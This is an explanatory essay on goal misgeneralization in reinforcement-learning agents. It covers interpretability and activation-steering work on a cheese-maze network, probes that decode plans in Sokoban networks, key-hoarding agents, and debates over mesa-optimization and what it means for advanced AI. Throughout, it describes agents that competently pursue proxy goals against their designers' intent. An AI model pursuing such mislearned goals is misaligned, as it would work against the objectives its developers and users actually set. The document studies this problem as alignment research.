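The evidence so far about an agent's objective has come from where it walks. Mini and colleagues, in a project that Alexander Turner supervised, also looked inside one of the cheese-maze networks. They chose a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5×5 area, because it sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes ignores it. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers.

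### Drawing the policy as arrows

At each step the network assigns a probability to five actions, which are the four moves and standing still. Because it has no memory, these probabilities depend only on the current image. The researchers could therefore put the mouse on every open square of a maze in turn, run the network once for each, and record the whole policy for that maze. On each square they drew an arrow with the components

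```
x = P(right) − P(left)
y = P(up)    − P(down)
```

If the probabilities are 0.6 for right, 0.1 for left, 0.2 for up and 0.05 for down, the arrow is (0.5, 0.15), which is fairly long and points mostly right. A short arrow is ambiguous, since the network may put most of the probability on standing still or split it between opposite directions.

The agent picks its actions at random according to these probabilities, so single runs are noisy and the arrows show patterns more clearly. In one typical maze, the arrows lead to the cheese from nearby squares and toward the upper right from everywhere else. In some mazes, the agent goes to neither the cheese nor the upper-right corner. In one, it settles well below the corner, so these two goals don't fully describe its behavior.

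### When the mouse goes to the cheese

Mini and colleagues then tried to predict the agent's choice in mazes with a fork where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. Of the 11 measurements they considered, they based their main analysis on three that had robust effects:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese
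- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese

The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was larger. A logistic regression on all three correctly predicted whether it would reach the cheese in 82.4% of mazes held back for testing. Always predicting that it would reach the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time.

The third measurement, straight-line distance, is odd because the mouse can't walk through walls. The discounted return depends on the number of steps, so an agent that maximized it would ignore straight-line distance. But straight-line distance helped predict the mouse's choice even after accounting for the number of steps. The researchers conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. This seems plausible for a convolutional network, whose early layers combine information only from neighboring parts of the image.

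Whether the mouse went for the cheese could depend more on the cheese's distance from the upper-right corner than on the length of the detour. In one maze the mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese that lay toward that corner, and in another it passed up cheese two squares from its starting point.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers called activations, so the layer has 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around, watched the grids, and found 11 channels whose high values moved with the cheese.

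They tested these channels by replacing their activations with activations from a different maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the cheese is in a different place, the agent should act as if it had moved there. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was not. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry a little other information. The other 60% are not necessarily failures, because both cheese locations may lie in the same direction from the fork, or the agent may head for the corner either way.

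The researchers could also steer the agent by hand. They set a single activation in one of these channels, number 55, to +5.5, and the mouse often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese from the mazes, targeted each open square in turn and calculated

```
(p₁ · p₂ · ... · pₙ)^(1/n)
```

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n moves on the direct path to the target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

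These averages measure the probability of individual moves, not of reaching the target. If every move had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a pause or wrong turn about 1.3% of the time. With 0.695, it would do so about 2.6% of the time. The averages can't be converted into a failure rate, because a mouse that pauses or turns back may still arrive and probabilities vary along real paths. The paper reports that the edits worked less well in larger mazes and the farther the target was from the path between the mouse's starting point and the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese.

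The agent sometimes ignored the false cheese, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. This suggests that the edit changes where the network registers cheese, but not how strongly cheese attracts the agent relative to the corner.

Another edit supports this reading. The researchers ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and called the difference in activations the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector throughout the maze lowered the median probability of turning toward the cheese at the fork from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes, while adding it had almost no effect. The vector more likely represents the presence of cheese at a certain place than a general desire for cheese, since adding a vector for general desire should have made the mouse seek cheese more often. A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was in the same place.

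A similar vector for the corner worked the other way around. Adding it made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to. When the researchers added the corner vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, they got both effects, so the two influences seem to be at least partly separate inside the network.

### One objective or several cues

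Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context. A label such as "wants the corner" doesn't capture this dependence on context, because it predicts the same choice at every fork.

| Description of the agent | Prediction at the fork | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the corner | Always the corner | At most 28.6% |
| Wants the cheese | Always the cheese | 71.4% |
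| Responds to three distances | Depends on the maze | 82.4% |

The first figure is an upper limit because the agent sometimes reaches neither target. If the agent's choice of target depends on the maze's layout, a few tests can also mislead a designer. The agent would look well trained if the cheese were near the upper right in those tests, and indifferent to cheese if it were far from that corner.

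One reply is that a mixture of cues can still be a single objective, just a more complicated one. The regression can in fact be rewritten this way. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the three distances and the b's are fitted numbers, then

```
U(cheese) − U(corner) = b₀ − b₁·d₁ − b₂·d₂ − b₃·d₃
P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[U(cheese) − U(corner)]))
```

An agent that values the two targets according to the first line and chooses between them with some randomness, according to the second line, behaves exactly as the regression predicts. The reply is therefore correct, but the new objective contains the same fitted numbers as the list of cues, and its predictions are right equally often.

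A simple objective is attractive mainly because it predicts behavior in situations nobody has observed. If the mouse "wants the cheese", it should go to the cheese in a maze of any size, or to one of the cheeses if there are two. The fitted objective gives little guidance about two cheeses, and it may no longer hold in much larger mazes. At the extreme, an objective can fit perfectly and predict nothing, like that of the bottle cap. The list of cues has the same trouble with new situations, but it also fits what the researchers found inside the network, where they could change the response to the cheese and the pull of the corner with different edits.

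### Plans inside a network that plays Sokoban

None of this shows whether the mouse network compares possible routes before it moves, as a mesa-optimizer would. The best evidence that small networks can do something like this comes from Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

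The networks in these studies are recurrent. The main one has three layers, each with a grid of memory that matches the board. All three layers run three times before every move. Training is model-free, meaning the network gets no simulator of the game to plan with.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and which way. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for that square, but it predicted far better than a probe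 given the board itself.

Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They changed as the network kept computing. In one level, the decoded plan first took an obvious route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps at the start of a level, its plan became more accurate over the 15 extra rounds of computation.

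To check whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route. They edited the agent's memory to mark the short route as unused and to point the agent, or a box, toward the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with random probes.

| Edited layer | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
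|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These levels were handmade and fairly simple. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar network on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Editing the network's plan for a box changed the next move as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when an edit had to work for at least one of the three alternative directions without an obvious deadlock.

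The agent sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, although each step lowers its score by 0.1 points. Its plan was usually worse than average when a circle began, and the plan improved faster during the circle than at comparable times. Forcing the agent to wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. Training seems to have rewarded the agent for delaying a risky push while its plan was still developing.

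### Whether the network searches

A network can form a plan without searching for it. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) define search as generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best one. They found no sign that the network stored a value for each competing plan, and tentatively concluded that it does not search in this sense.

A later study of the same network found more of the mechanism. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, identified channels that mark the squares where a box or the agent will move in a certain direction. The network builds its plan in these channels roughly as follows:

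1. It marks possible first moves next to the boxes and possible last moves next to the targets.
2. It extends these paths square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Where a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another path can form.
4. If two paths leave a box in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the other.

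The researchers confirmed the last step by deleting the connections between two directions, after which both paths stayed active. They tested whether the network relies on these channels by repeatedly erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% when they erased 59 path channels, but by only 10.5% when they erased the other 37. Four more networks, trained from different random seeds, had the same main components.

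Taufeeque and colleagues conclude in this 2025 paper that agents with mesa-optimization exist. This is a stronger claim than their evidence for planning. The network does develop competing paths and choose between them, which the earlier study had not found. However, the values in the path channels do not reflect the cost of each step. The network tends to choose short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. One could reasonably object that a race between paths is not the same as scoring them on an objective, which the definition in "Risks from Learned Optimization" requires. (Whether an agent needs to search at all in order to have a goal is a separate question.)

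The Sokoban studies also did not test networks in settings where a proxy conflicted with the intended goal. They show that a network with 1.29 million parameters can learn to plan, but not that a planning network will pursue the wrong objective.

### What this implies for the keys-and-chests agent

The keys-and-chests agent of Langosco and colleagues had a feedforward network with no memory, so it could not improve a plan from one step to the next, but it could still have formed a new plan at every step. Bush and colleagues found preliminary evidence of such planning in a feedforward network trained on Sokoban. The plan they decoded for the boxes improved over about the first ten of the network's 24 blocks of layers. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also found that a feedforward network computed a long-term plan in a single pass.

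We might expect the key collector to plan less than the Sokoban agents, because some mistakes in Sokoban are permanent, while collecting keys and chests in a poor order reduced the key collector's return by only a few percent. The feedforward Sokoban networks were also deeper than the 15-layer mouse network, which gave them more layers in which to extend a plan.

The 2022 paper did not analyze the internals of the keys-and-chests agent. Two searches of arXiv found no later analysis, although a blog or forum may contain one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues judged their new agents by behavior.

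The methods from Sokoban could help decide between the descriptions of the key collector. In a level with surplus keys, a probe could predict which keys and chests the agent will visit over its next 50 steps. If the agent plans to collect every key before opening the remaining chests, the decoded route should pass through the keys before those chests. If it goes to whatever is nearest, the network may contain little information about anything beyond the next object.

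## What the examples assume when they say an agent has a goal

Even a perfectly decoded route would only show where the key collector is about to go. Whether it "wants keys" depends on what we mean by that, and people who discuss these examples have meant at least three different things:

1. An observer who assumes that the agent pursues keys can predict what it does, even in mazes nobody has tried yet.
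2. Something inside the network represents keys as a target, and changing it would change where the agent goes.
3. The network searches. It generates possible plans, scores them by how many keys they collect, and acts on a good one.

The agent has a behavioral objective if the first claim is true, and it is a mesa-optimizer if the third is true. The keys-and-chests experiments offer some evidence for the first claim and almost none for the other two.

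An agent can satisfy one claim without the others. A mouse that followed a fixed table of moves, one for each square and all leading to the top-right corner, would behave predictably without comparing any routes. Researchers could redirect the mouse by editing channels in the cheese-maze network, which supports the second claim for cheese, but nobody has shown that the network searches. A network that does search can also be hard to predict, because it may wrongly forecast the results of its plans in a new maze and miss its own target.

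This last case suggests another explanation for hoarding. Suppose two agents both search, but score their plans differently:

```
Agent A:  score = keys the plan collects
Agent B:  score = chests the plan is expected to open
                = keys the plan collects, if every key finds a chest
```

Agent B values only chests, but it expects every key to open one. This was true in training, where chests always outnumbered keys. It is false in the test, where B collects surplus keys just as A does. Unlike A, B has the right goal, and it collects the surplus keys because its belief about the game is wrong.

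The agents' test scores would not distinguish these cases, but the remedy might differ. If B could learn during an episode, it might notice its keys piling up and stop collecting them, while A would have no reason to stop. Checking whether the critic's estimate rises at a useless key would help here too, since a rise would be a false prediction about chests, though the actor might not rely on it.

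### The bottle cap's objective

If having a goal only means that some objective fits the behavior, then everything has a goal. Hubinger and colleagues give an objective that works for any system:

```
O = 1 if the actions are the ones the system in fact takes, 0 otherwise
```

If an objective gives the highest possible score to whatever a system does, a bottle cap gets that score in every situation, and so does an agent that walks in circles because it is lost. Such an objective is useless for prediction because we have to know what the system does before we can write the objective down.

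"Collect keys" is more informative because it predicts that the agent will pass up a chest for a key, and a test could show that prediction to be wrong. An objective can be informative in this way even if the system computes nothing. One forum commenter, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, gave the example of a tree that behaves as if it maximizes the sunlight on its leaves. Treating the tree as if it had this aim helps us predict how it will grow, whether or not anything in it represents sunlight. Dennett calls this approach the intentional stance.

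Defining a behavioral objective as the output of perfect inverse reinforcement learning does not remove the difficulty. Another commenter objected that nobody has said what "perfect" means. The definition does not specify whether the agent acts optimally or has biases, what counts as an action, or how to choose between reward functions that fit the training data equally well. The first gap matters for agents A and B. If the method assumes that agents understand the game, it will infer that B values keys. If it allows for false beliefs, it can't distinguish A from B.

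Langosco and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on inferring rewards, between harmless ambiguities, which no choice of levels could resolve, and ambiguities that some level could resolve. Multiplying every reward by ten is harmless because it changes the reward function but not which policies are better than others, so the agent's behavior would not show the difference in any level. The ambiguity between seeking doors and seeking red things is of the second kind, because a level with a blue door can show which one the agent seeks.

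### Whether the network has to search

In the proposal that introduced the green arrow, Hubinger held that only a network that does some internal search can have capabilities that generalize and an objective that does not. On this view, a network that does no search has no objective that could fail to generalize. In a new maze, a network that searches can work out a new route to its old target, while one that relies on habits will do well only if those habits happen to suit the maze.

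"Risks from Learned Optimization" is more cautious. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to keep pursuing its mesa-objective after a distribution shift, because it computes its actions from that objective. But they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. They treat a connection between the two as a reasonable assumption that needs more work.

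Shah disagreed with Hubinger's requirement. He thought a network could learn heuristics that don't look like search but still work well in new situations, and that an observer could take the intentional stance toward it and infer a behavioral objective. "Go to the nearest key" is such a heuristic. It works in mazes the agent has never seen, and it can lead the agent to hoard keys without comparing plans.

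The experiments since then mostly favor Shah. The cheese-maze mouse finds its way through unfamiliar mazes to the wrong place, yet the best available account explains its behavior by a set of context-dependent cues. This doesn't refute Hubinger, since the network may do some search that nobody has found, and the Sokoban studies show that small networks can learn to plan. But researchers don't need to find a search in the network to establish that an agent competently pursues the wrong thing.

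*Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, a forum post, calls steering without search "mesa-control" and contrasts it with "mesa-search". It gives a reason to worry less about mesa-control, which is that a network would be unlikely to memorize effective strategies for an objective it was never trained on. This is a good argument against worrying about objectives that have little to do with the training task, but it is much weaker for keys, because the agent had to learn to find keys in order to open chests. Similarly, the mouse learned to reach the corner because the cheese was there.

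The same post also shows that steering is hard to define. Richard Ngo objected that an earlier definition covered any highly competent policy. The revised definition excludes totally myopic policies, such as one that answers each question well without steering the world in any direction. But the post does not settle what "totally myopic" means. An agent that goes to whatever object is nearest would be hard to classify, since it may plan only as far as the next object.

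### Why the distinction might matter

The dispute also came up under Barnett's proposal. In *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, Mikulik doubted that key collecting would be enough evidence of mesa-optimization if the agent's policy was very simple. He saw room for philosophical disagreement, but thought a working example would at least give people a concrete agent to disagree about. Shah asked why it mattered whether the agent was searching, since the argument for risk depends only on capabilities generalizing when the objective does not. Mikulik replied that he did not think mesa-optimization in particular was what mattered. He was only pointing out that an agent that fails in this way is not automatically a mesa-optimizer.

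Barnett agreed and said this was the reason for comparing the trained agent with two hand-programmed ones. But that comparison can only strengthen the first of the three claims. A programmer could write the key agent as a search over routes or as a list of rules, and if both versions took the same steps, the trained agent would resemble both equally.

In a later discussion, Shah separated three versions of the worry. In the most general, a system generalizes badly in some arbitrary way. In the middle version, it makes sense to describe the system as pursuing a goal, but the goal is wrong. In the most specific, the network contains an explicit search algorithm, a model of the world and a utility function. Shah thought readers of "Risks from Learned Optimization" tended to worry about the most specific version, and he wanted them to test their solutions against the middle one.

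Mikulik largely agreed. He was willing to drop the claim that trained agents are well described as optimizers, but not the claim that their goals will generally differ from the reward, however those goals are best described. Keys and chests is a much better example of the claim about goals than of the claim about optimizers.

Humans are hard to classify under the narrow definition. Hubinger told Mikulik that humans probably count as mesa-optimizers but are not central examples, and that a "bag of heuristics" probably wouldn't count unless the heuristics guided some planning process. Shah argued that if the term doesn't describe humans, it is the wrong term for the worry. This is a strong point because humans are the standard example of the problem.

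Researchers still have practical reasons to ask whether a network searches. Barnett warned that they might look inside a network for an explicit objective that isn't there. In a separate exchange, a researcher who co-wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization" argued that knowing how a system makes decisions helps us anticipate where our description of it will fail. For example, if the agent evaluates plans using a learned model of the maze, we should expect our description to fail where the model is wrong. A behavioral description alone doesn't explain why it has been accurate so far.

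The training method may matter too. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to predict the return from each possible action and takes the action with the highest prediction, which the same author tentatively thought might count as a rudimentary form of optimization. PPO, the method used to train the maze and key agents, adjusts the policy directly. It doesn't require the actor to represent an objective or use one to compare actions.

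Langosco and colleagues write that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization". They consider goal misgeneralization distinct from mesa-optimization because an agent can misgeneralize without being a mesa-optimizer, and a mesa-optimizer with the correct objective can still pursue it by undesirable means. They add that under a sufficiently broad definition of mesa-optimization, goal misgeneralization might be the same thing as misaligned mesa-optimization. A forum commenter who recalled writing the quoted sentence, presumably one of the paper's authors, later called the question a matter of definition and said it now seemed reasonable to call an agent that reliably solves mazes an optimizer, even if it does no explicit search.

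### A maze solver and a cat classifier

A reader of a popular forum introduction to inner alignment asked how the maze examples differ from ordinary errors in machine learning. The introduction describes an image classifier that learns from pictures in which all the cats are white and ends up answering "yes" to anything white with four legs. It then describes a program trained on mazes where the shortest path always leads through red doors and the exit is also a red door. This program repeatedly searches for the next red door, exploring all paths in parallel and discarding the others as soon as one reaches a door.

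The maze program and the classifier both learned a feature that went together with the right answer in training, and both will fail when it no longer does. The first difference proposed between them was that the maze program runs a search while the classifier applies rules. A reader objected that any set of rules is a step-by-step procedure, which one could probably redescribe as a search over some space. One could also redescribe the maze program as applying a single rule, "return the shortest path to the red door".

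The author admitted having no simple way to distinguish searching from following rules. The author's best suggestion was that a system becomes potentially dangerous when it has a very large set of possible outputs and some of them are harmful. That is a sensible condition for danger, but it doesn't separate the two. The author also proposed a spectrum of competence instead of a sharp boundary.

Another commenter more usefully suggested looking at what happens when conditions change. Rules learned in training become less reliable as situations get less familiar, while a system that plans can revise or replace its rules. If a corridor in a maze is blocked, a program that searches for red doors will find another way around, but one that has memorized turns will not. The classifier cannot recover in a comparable way, because it gives its answer in one step and does not act toward a result. The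 difference is therefore partly testable, although a good enough set of rules would also get around the blocked corridor.

Even looking inside a network doesn't always settle the matter. A forum post titled *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a convolutional network that finds the path between two points roughly as follows:

1. It marks the start and the goal as positive and every dead end as negative.
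2. It spreads these marks along the corridors.
3. At an intersection, it waits until marks have arrived from all the paths but one.
4. If all of those marks are negative, it continues with a negative mark. If one is positive, it continues with a positive mark.

When the procedure finishes, the positive squares form the route. The network never lists or scores complete routes, so in one sense it only applies a local rule repeatedly. But the procedure connects any two points in a maze without loops, and the post calls it "technically a learned optimizer". If the goal moved, the same rule would find a route to it. The network seems closer to having a target than the fixed table of moves does, because the target is a separate input to the procedure.

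### A test that compares goals with fixed rules

Langosco and colleagues tried to make the behavioral sense of a goal precise. They adapted a method by Orseau, McGill and Legg that compares two kinds of explanation for a trajectory, τ, which is the record of what a system did in one episode. An "agent" acts to achieve some goal, while a "device" follows a fixed rule. The method calculates how probable the trajectory is under a weighted mixture of each kind:

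```
p_agt(τ) = sum over goals R of    p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)
p_dev(τ) = sum over devices d of  p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)
```

The weights η are the plausibility of each goal or device before anyone sees the trajectory. Under this definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average over its trajectories. Given a trajectory τ, the probability of each candidate goal R is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R).

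The test of the method uses a 20-by-20 gridworld. Each candidate goal is to be at a particular square, and all goals have equal weight. An agent moves toward its goal but takes a random action with probability ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. A device follows a rule that chooses a move based only on whether the cell in front of it is empty, a wall, the start or the goal. It makes random moves in the same way as the agent.

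The weights are what keep the bottle cap's objective from winning. Suppose a trajectory has ten steps, there are 400 candidate squares, and at each step exactly one of the four moves leads toward the right square. The goal of reaching that square then contributes

```
(1/400) · ∫₀¹ (1 − 3ε/4)¹⁰ dε  ≈  0.0025 · 0.12  ≈  0.0003
```

The trivial alternative is an objective of following exactly this path. Ten-step paths allow 4¹⁰, or about a million, such objectives. If they have equal weight, the one that fits contributes only about 0.000001, even though it predicts every step perfectly. Reaching a square is a roughly 300 times better explanation because it is one of a few hundred possible objectives rather than one of about a million.

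Langosco and colleagues applied the test to four kinds of behavior. The middle columns of the table give negative logarithms, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behavior | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Takes the shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
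| Moves at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Takes the shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the last column follows from the other two. For the second row, which is the case of goal misgeneralization,

```
P(agent | τ) = 1 / (1 + exp(14.1 − 30)) ≈ 0.9999999
```

The trajectory is about eight million times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. The same formula gives 0.047 for the third row, not the printed 0.0674, but rounding in the logarithms could explain the difference.

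The test classifies all four behaviors as intended, but this was close to the easiest possible case. The experimenters scripted the trajectories instead of taking them from a trained network, and they used shortest paths for the three goal-directed rows. They also supplied the list of goals, which always included the right one. The test therefore only had to match shortest paths to a square with a model of agents that head for squares.

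The third row is also less informative than it looks. A given sequence of fifty random moves in four directions has a probability of 4⁻⁵⁰, whose negative natural logarithm is about 69.3. Both explanations therefore do about as badly as chance, although the device explanation is slightly better than the other.

The devices are weak alternatives to agents. If a device's rule depends only on the four types of cell, there are just 4⁴ = 256 rules, and none of them can steer reliably toward a chosen square in open space. The mouse with a fixed table of moves could, and the test would probably classify it as an agent. That is reasonable if "goal" refers to behavior, as it does for Langosco and colleagues, but it means a positive result supports only the first of the three claims.

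Langosco and colleagues did not run the test on keys and chests, where it would be much harder. Instead of "be at this square", the test would need goals such as "collect keys", which concern a whole series of stops. To find the probability of a trajectory under such a goal, the experimenter needs to know what an agent with that goal would do. Even in a small level, ten keys can be collected in over 3.6 million different orders. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that useful weights for the goals are hard to choose.

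### What counts as a low reward

Langosco and colleagues' definition requires an agent to be goal-directed and to earn low reward, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that only goal-directedness is formally defined. The omission matters because nothing besides the low-reward condition requires the agent's goal to be wrong. If walls enclosed every chest in a level, an agent that sought only chests would earn nothing while still acting purposefully. It would seem to meet the definition unless low reward were adjusted for what was achievable.

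One option is to measure regret, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues do, by comparing the agent with the best possible policy. This handles the enclosed chests, but someone still has to choose how much regret counts as misgeneralization. In the earlier example with five chests, the agent that hoarded keys still got 90% to 98% of the best return, which few people would call low. If misgeneralization requires a low return, an agent could collect every surplus key in the maze without misgeneralizing.

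Marklund and colleagues object more generally that falling short of the best result need not be harmful. They propose comparing an agent with what would happen if nobody deployed it, which they call the baseline value. To measure how bad a harmful outcome is, they use a second reference point, the orthogonal value, which is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want. Performance V is catastrophic to degree x, between 0 and 1, if

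```
V ≤ baseline − x · (baseline − orthogonal)
```

In their own gridworld example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that scores 3.9 has removed half of the benefit that would exist without it.

In keys and chests, an agent can't do harm in the sense of getting a lower return than if nobody had run it. If nobody runs the agent, no chest opens and the return is zero. The game has no penalties, so even an agent that only hoards keys can't score below that. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the agent that followed the anti-expert did end up below zero, so a goal can misgeneralize with or without the agent doing harm. It seems better to treat what an agent pursues and whether it does harm as separate questions, and to use keys and chests only for the first.

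### What the designer decides beforehand

The list of candidate goals can determine which goal an experimenter attributes to an agent. Suppose the experimenter considers three explanations of the key collector's behavior and gives them equal weight. The numbers below are invented.

| Explanation | Relative fit | Probability with two candidates | Probability with three candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
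| Opens chests | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Collects keys | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Goes to the nearest object | 1,000,000 | Not on the list | 0.999 |

If the experimenter considered only two possible goals, keys and chests, they would be almost certain that the agent wants keys. This certainty would show only that keys fit the agent's behavior better than chests do.

The experimenter also has to decide whether "go to the nearest object" is a goal or a device. It looks like a fixed rule, but an agent that values all objects equally and discounts the future very heavily would behave the same way. With a discount factor γ of 0.1, for example, an object one step closer is worth ten times as much. The behavior may count as goal misgeneralization if the experimenter classifies this explanation as a goal, but otherwise the agent may not count as goal-directed at all.

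Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives could explain what their agents did, and say that for their purposes it is enough to show that a plausible proxy exists. In CoinRun, they also tested whether the agent was moving right or heading for the wall. They report no similar test for the key collector.

A second decision is which object marks the goal. In the gridworld test, the same policy generated the first two rows of the table. It walks to a fixed square in both, and one counts as a success and the other as a failure only because of what the experimenters chose as the true goal. The green-arrow maze has the same problem. Keys and chests is clearer because the reward for opening a chest still applies during the test, so the designer doesn't have to decide afterwards what the agent should have learned.

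The formula for p_agt also assumes that an agent pursues one goal throughout a trajectory. An agent that collected all the keys and then opened all the chests would fit this assumption badly. If we took its goal to be keys, the second half of its route would look like noise, and if we took it to be chests, much of the first half would. The maze mouse also fits poorly, because its target depends on the layout.

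A goal might also vary from one training run to the next. Langosco and colleagues state that the behavior in each of their experiments was consistent across multiple random seeds. This is some reassurance about the key collector, though they give no figures.

An experimenter could relax the assumption by letting the goal change during an episode. This would accommodate the agent that turns from keys to chests, but each additional change makes it easier to fit goals to behavior that isn't goal-directed. If the goal could change at every step without penalty, the experimenter could fit any trajectory perfectly with some sequence of goals, just as the bottle cap's objective perfectly fits its behavior.

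## What has been inferred from the examples about advanced AI

Writers on advanced AI usually set aside these problems of definition and cite the examples as cases of agents that learned the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses CoinRun to illustrate that an agent can learn a wrong goal even when its designers specify the right one perfectly, since the agent earned its reward if and only if it collected the coin. One trained agent is enough to show that this is possible, even with the definitions unsettled. Other writers conclude that it is likely, or that it will happen in systems with abilities no maze agent had, but those conclusions need further premises.

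### Keys, calories and evolution

In Barnett's comparison of keys with calories, evolution corresponds to training, genetic fitness to the base objective, and eating to the proxy. People still crave calories now that food is plentiful, sometimes so much that the craving harms their ability to reproduce.

A reader of the proposal added the opposite case. Sunlight and the company of other people used to be plentiful and are now scarcer, and many people miss them but make little effort to get them. Chests were likewise so common in training that the agent had little need to look for them, which is a disadvantage once they are rare.

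The game is an example of this pattern in a neural network, but it gives no reason to expect the pattern from selection processes in general. Hubinger and colleagues call their own comparison with evolution an "evocative analogy" and do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. They also treat it as something of an existence proof, since evolution produced people who can decide not to have children. On the podcast AXRP, Hubinger defended the comparison on the grounds that humans are the only example we have of a selection process producing a highly intelligent system. He also warned that it is easy to go astray by forgetting that humans are not machine learning models.

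"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes differences between evolution and machine learning that support a substantial objection to the analogy between them. Evolution selects DNA, which determines the structure of a brain only indirectly, while most machine learning adjusts a network's parameters directly. Early humans also couldn't learn from their senses that DNA exists or how their actions affected their genetic fitness, so they would have needed an inborn model of both to care about spreading their genes. Food and pain were much easier to specify because they are closely related to what people sense. Proxies like these were therefore easier for evolution to produce than a goal of spreading genes, but the same may not be true for a network whose input contains a lot of information about its task.

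The keys-and-chests experiment shows that a lack of information about the base objective is not the only possible source of proxies. The agent could see the chests and received its reward as soon as it opened one, so the base objective wasn't hidden from it as DNA was from early humans. It still went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use.

The essay *unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AI trained by current methods will have preferences very different from ours. According to the essay, they support this with an analogy to evolution instead of a theory that data could falsify. Experiments with keys and chests can answer this complaint because they test falsifiable claims. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for example, found conditions under which the hoarding of keys went away. But their result also shows a limit of the analogy, because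 a designer who foresees plentiful keys can put them in the training levels, while evolution could not prepare early humans for supermarkets.

### From useful means to goals

Keys, like calories, are a means that an agent may come to pursue for its own sake. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) use the experiment to illustrate goal misgeneralization, calling the chests "boxes". They write that the policy competently collected many keys, most of which were no longer useful. "Most" slightly overstates the evidence, since an agent that collected every key and opened every chest would have used half of the keys.

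Ngo and colleagues attribute such failures to spurious correlations between rewards and features of small environments. They expect training on a wider range of tasks to remove many of these correlations, but not all. For example, many real-world tasks require resources, so training might consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring them. Keys and money help the agent earn its reward, so the word "spurious" fits them less well than it fits the end of a CoinRun level. Their usefulness also makes their correlation with reward harder to remove, because an agent that ignored keys would never open a chest.

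This argument is easy to confuse with the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2012. It holds that some subgoals, such as acquiring resources, are useful for achieving almost any final goal. An agent could therefore gather resources because they help it achieve its goal, without having misgeneralized. Surplus keys don't help with anything in the game, so the key collector is not an example of instrumental convergence. At most, it shows that an agent can keep pursuing a means after the means has stopped being useful.

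An earlier version of the paper, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), makes a similar distinction in an endnote. Under a strict reading of its definition, a policy has a goal only if it pursues that goal even when doing so isn't instrumentally useful. Surplus keys are a good test of this. But the definition also requires the policy to predict which plans lead to which outcomes and choose its actions accordingly, and nobody has looked for such predictions inside the key collector.

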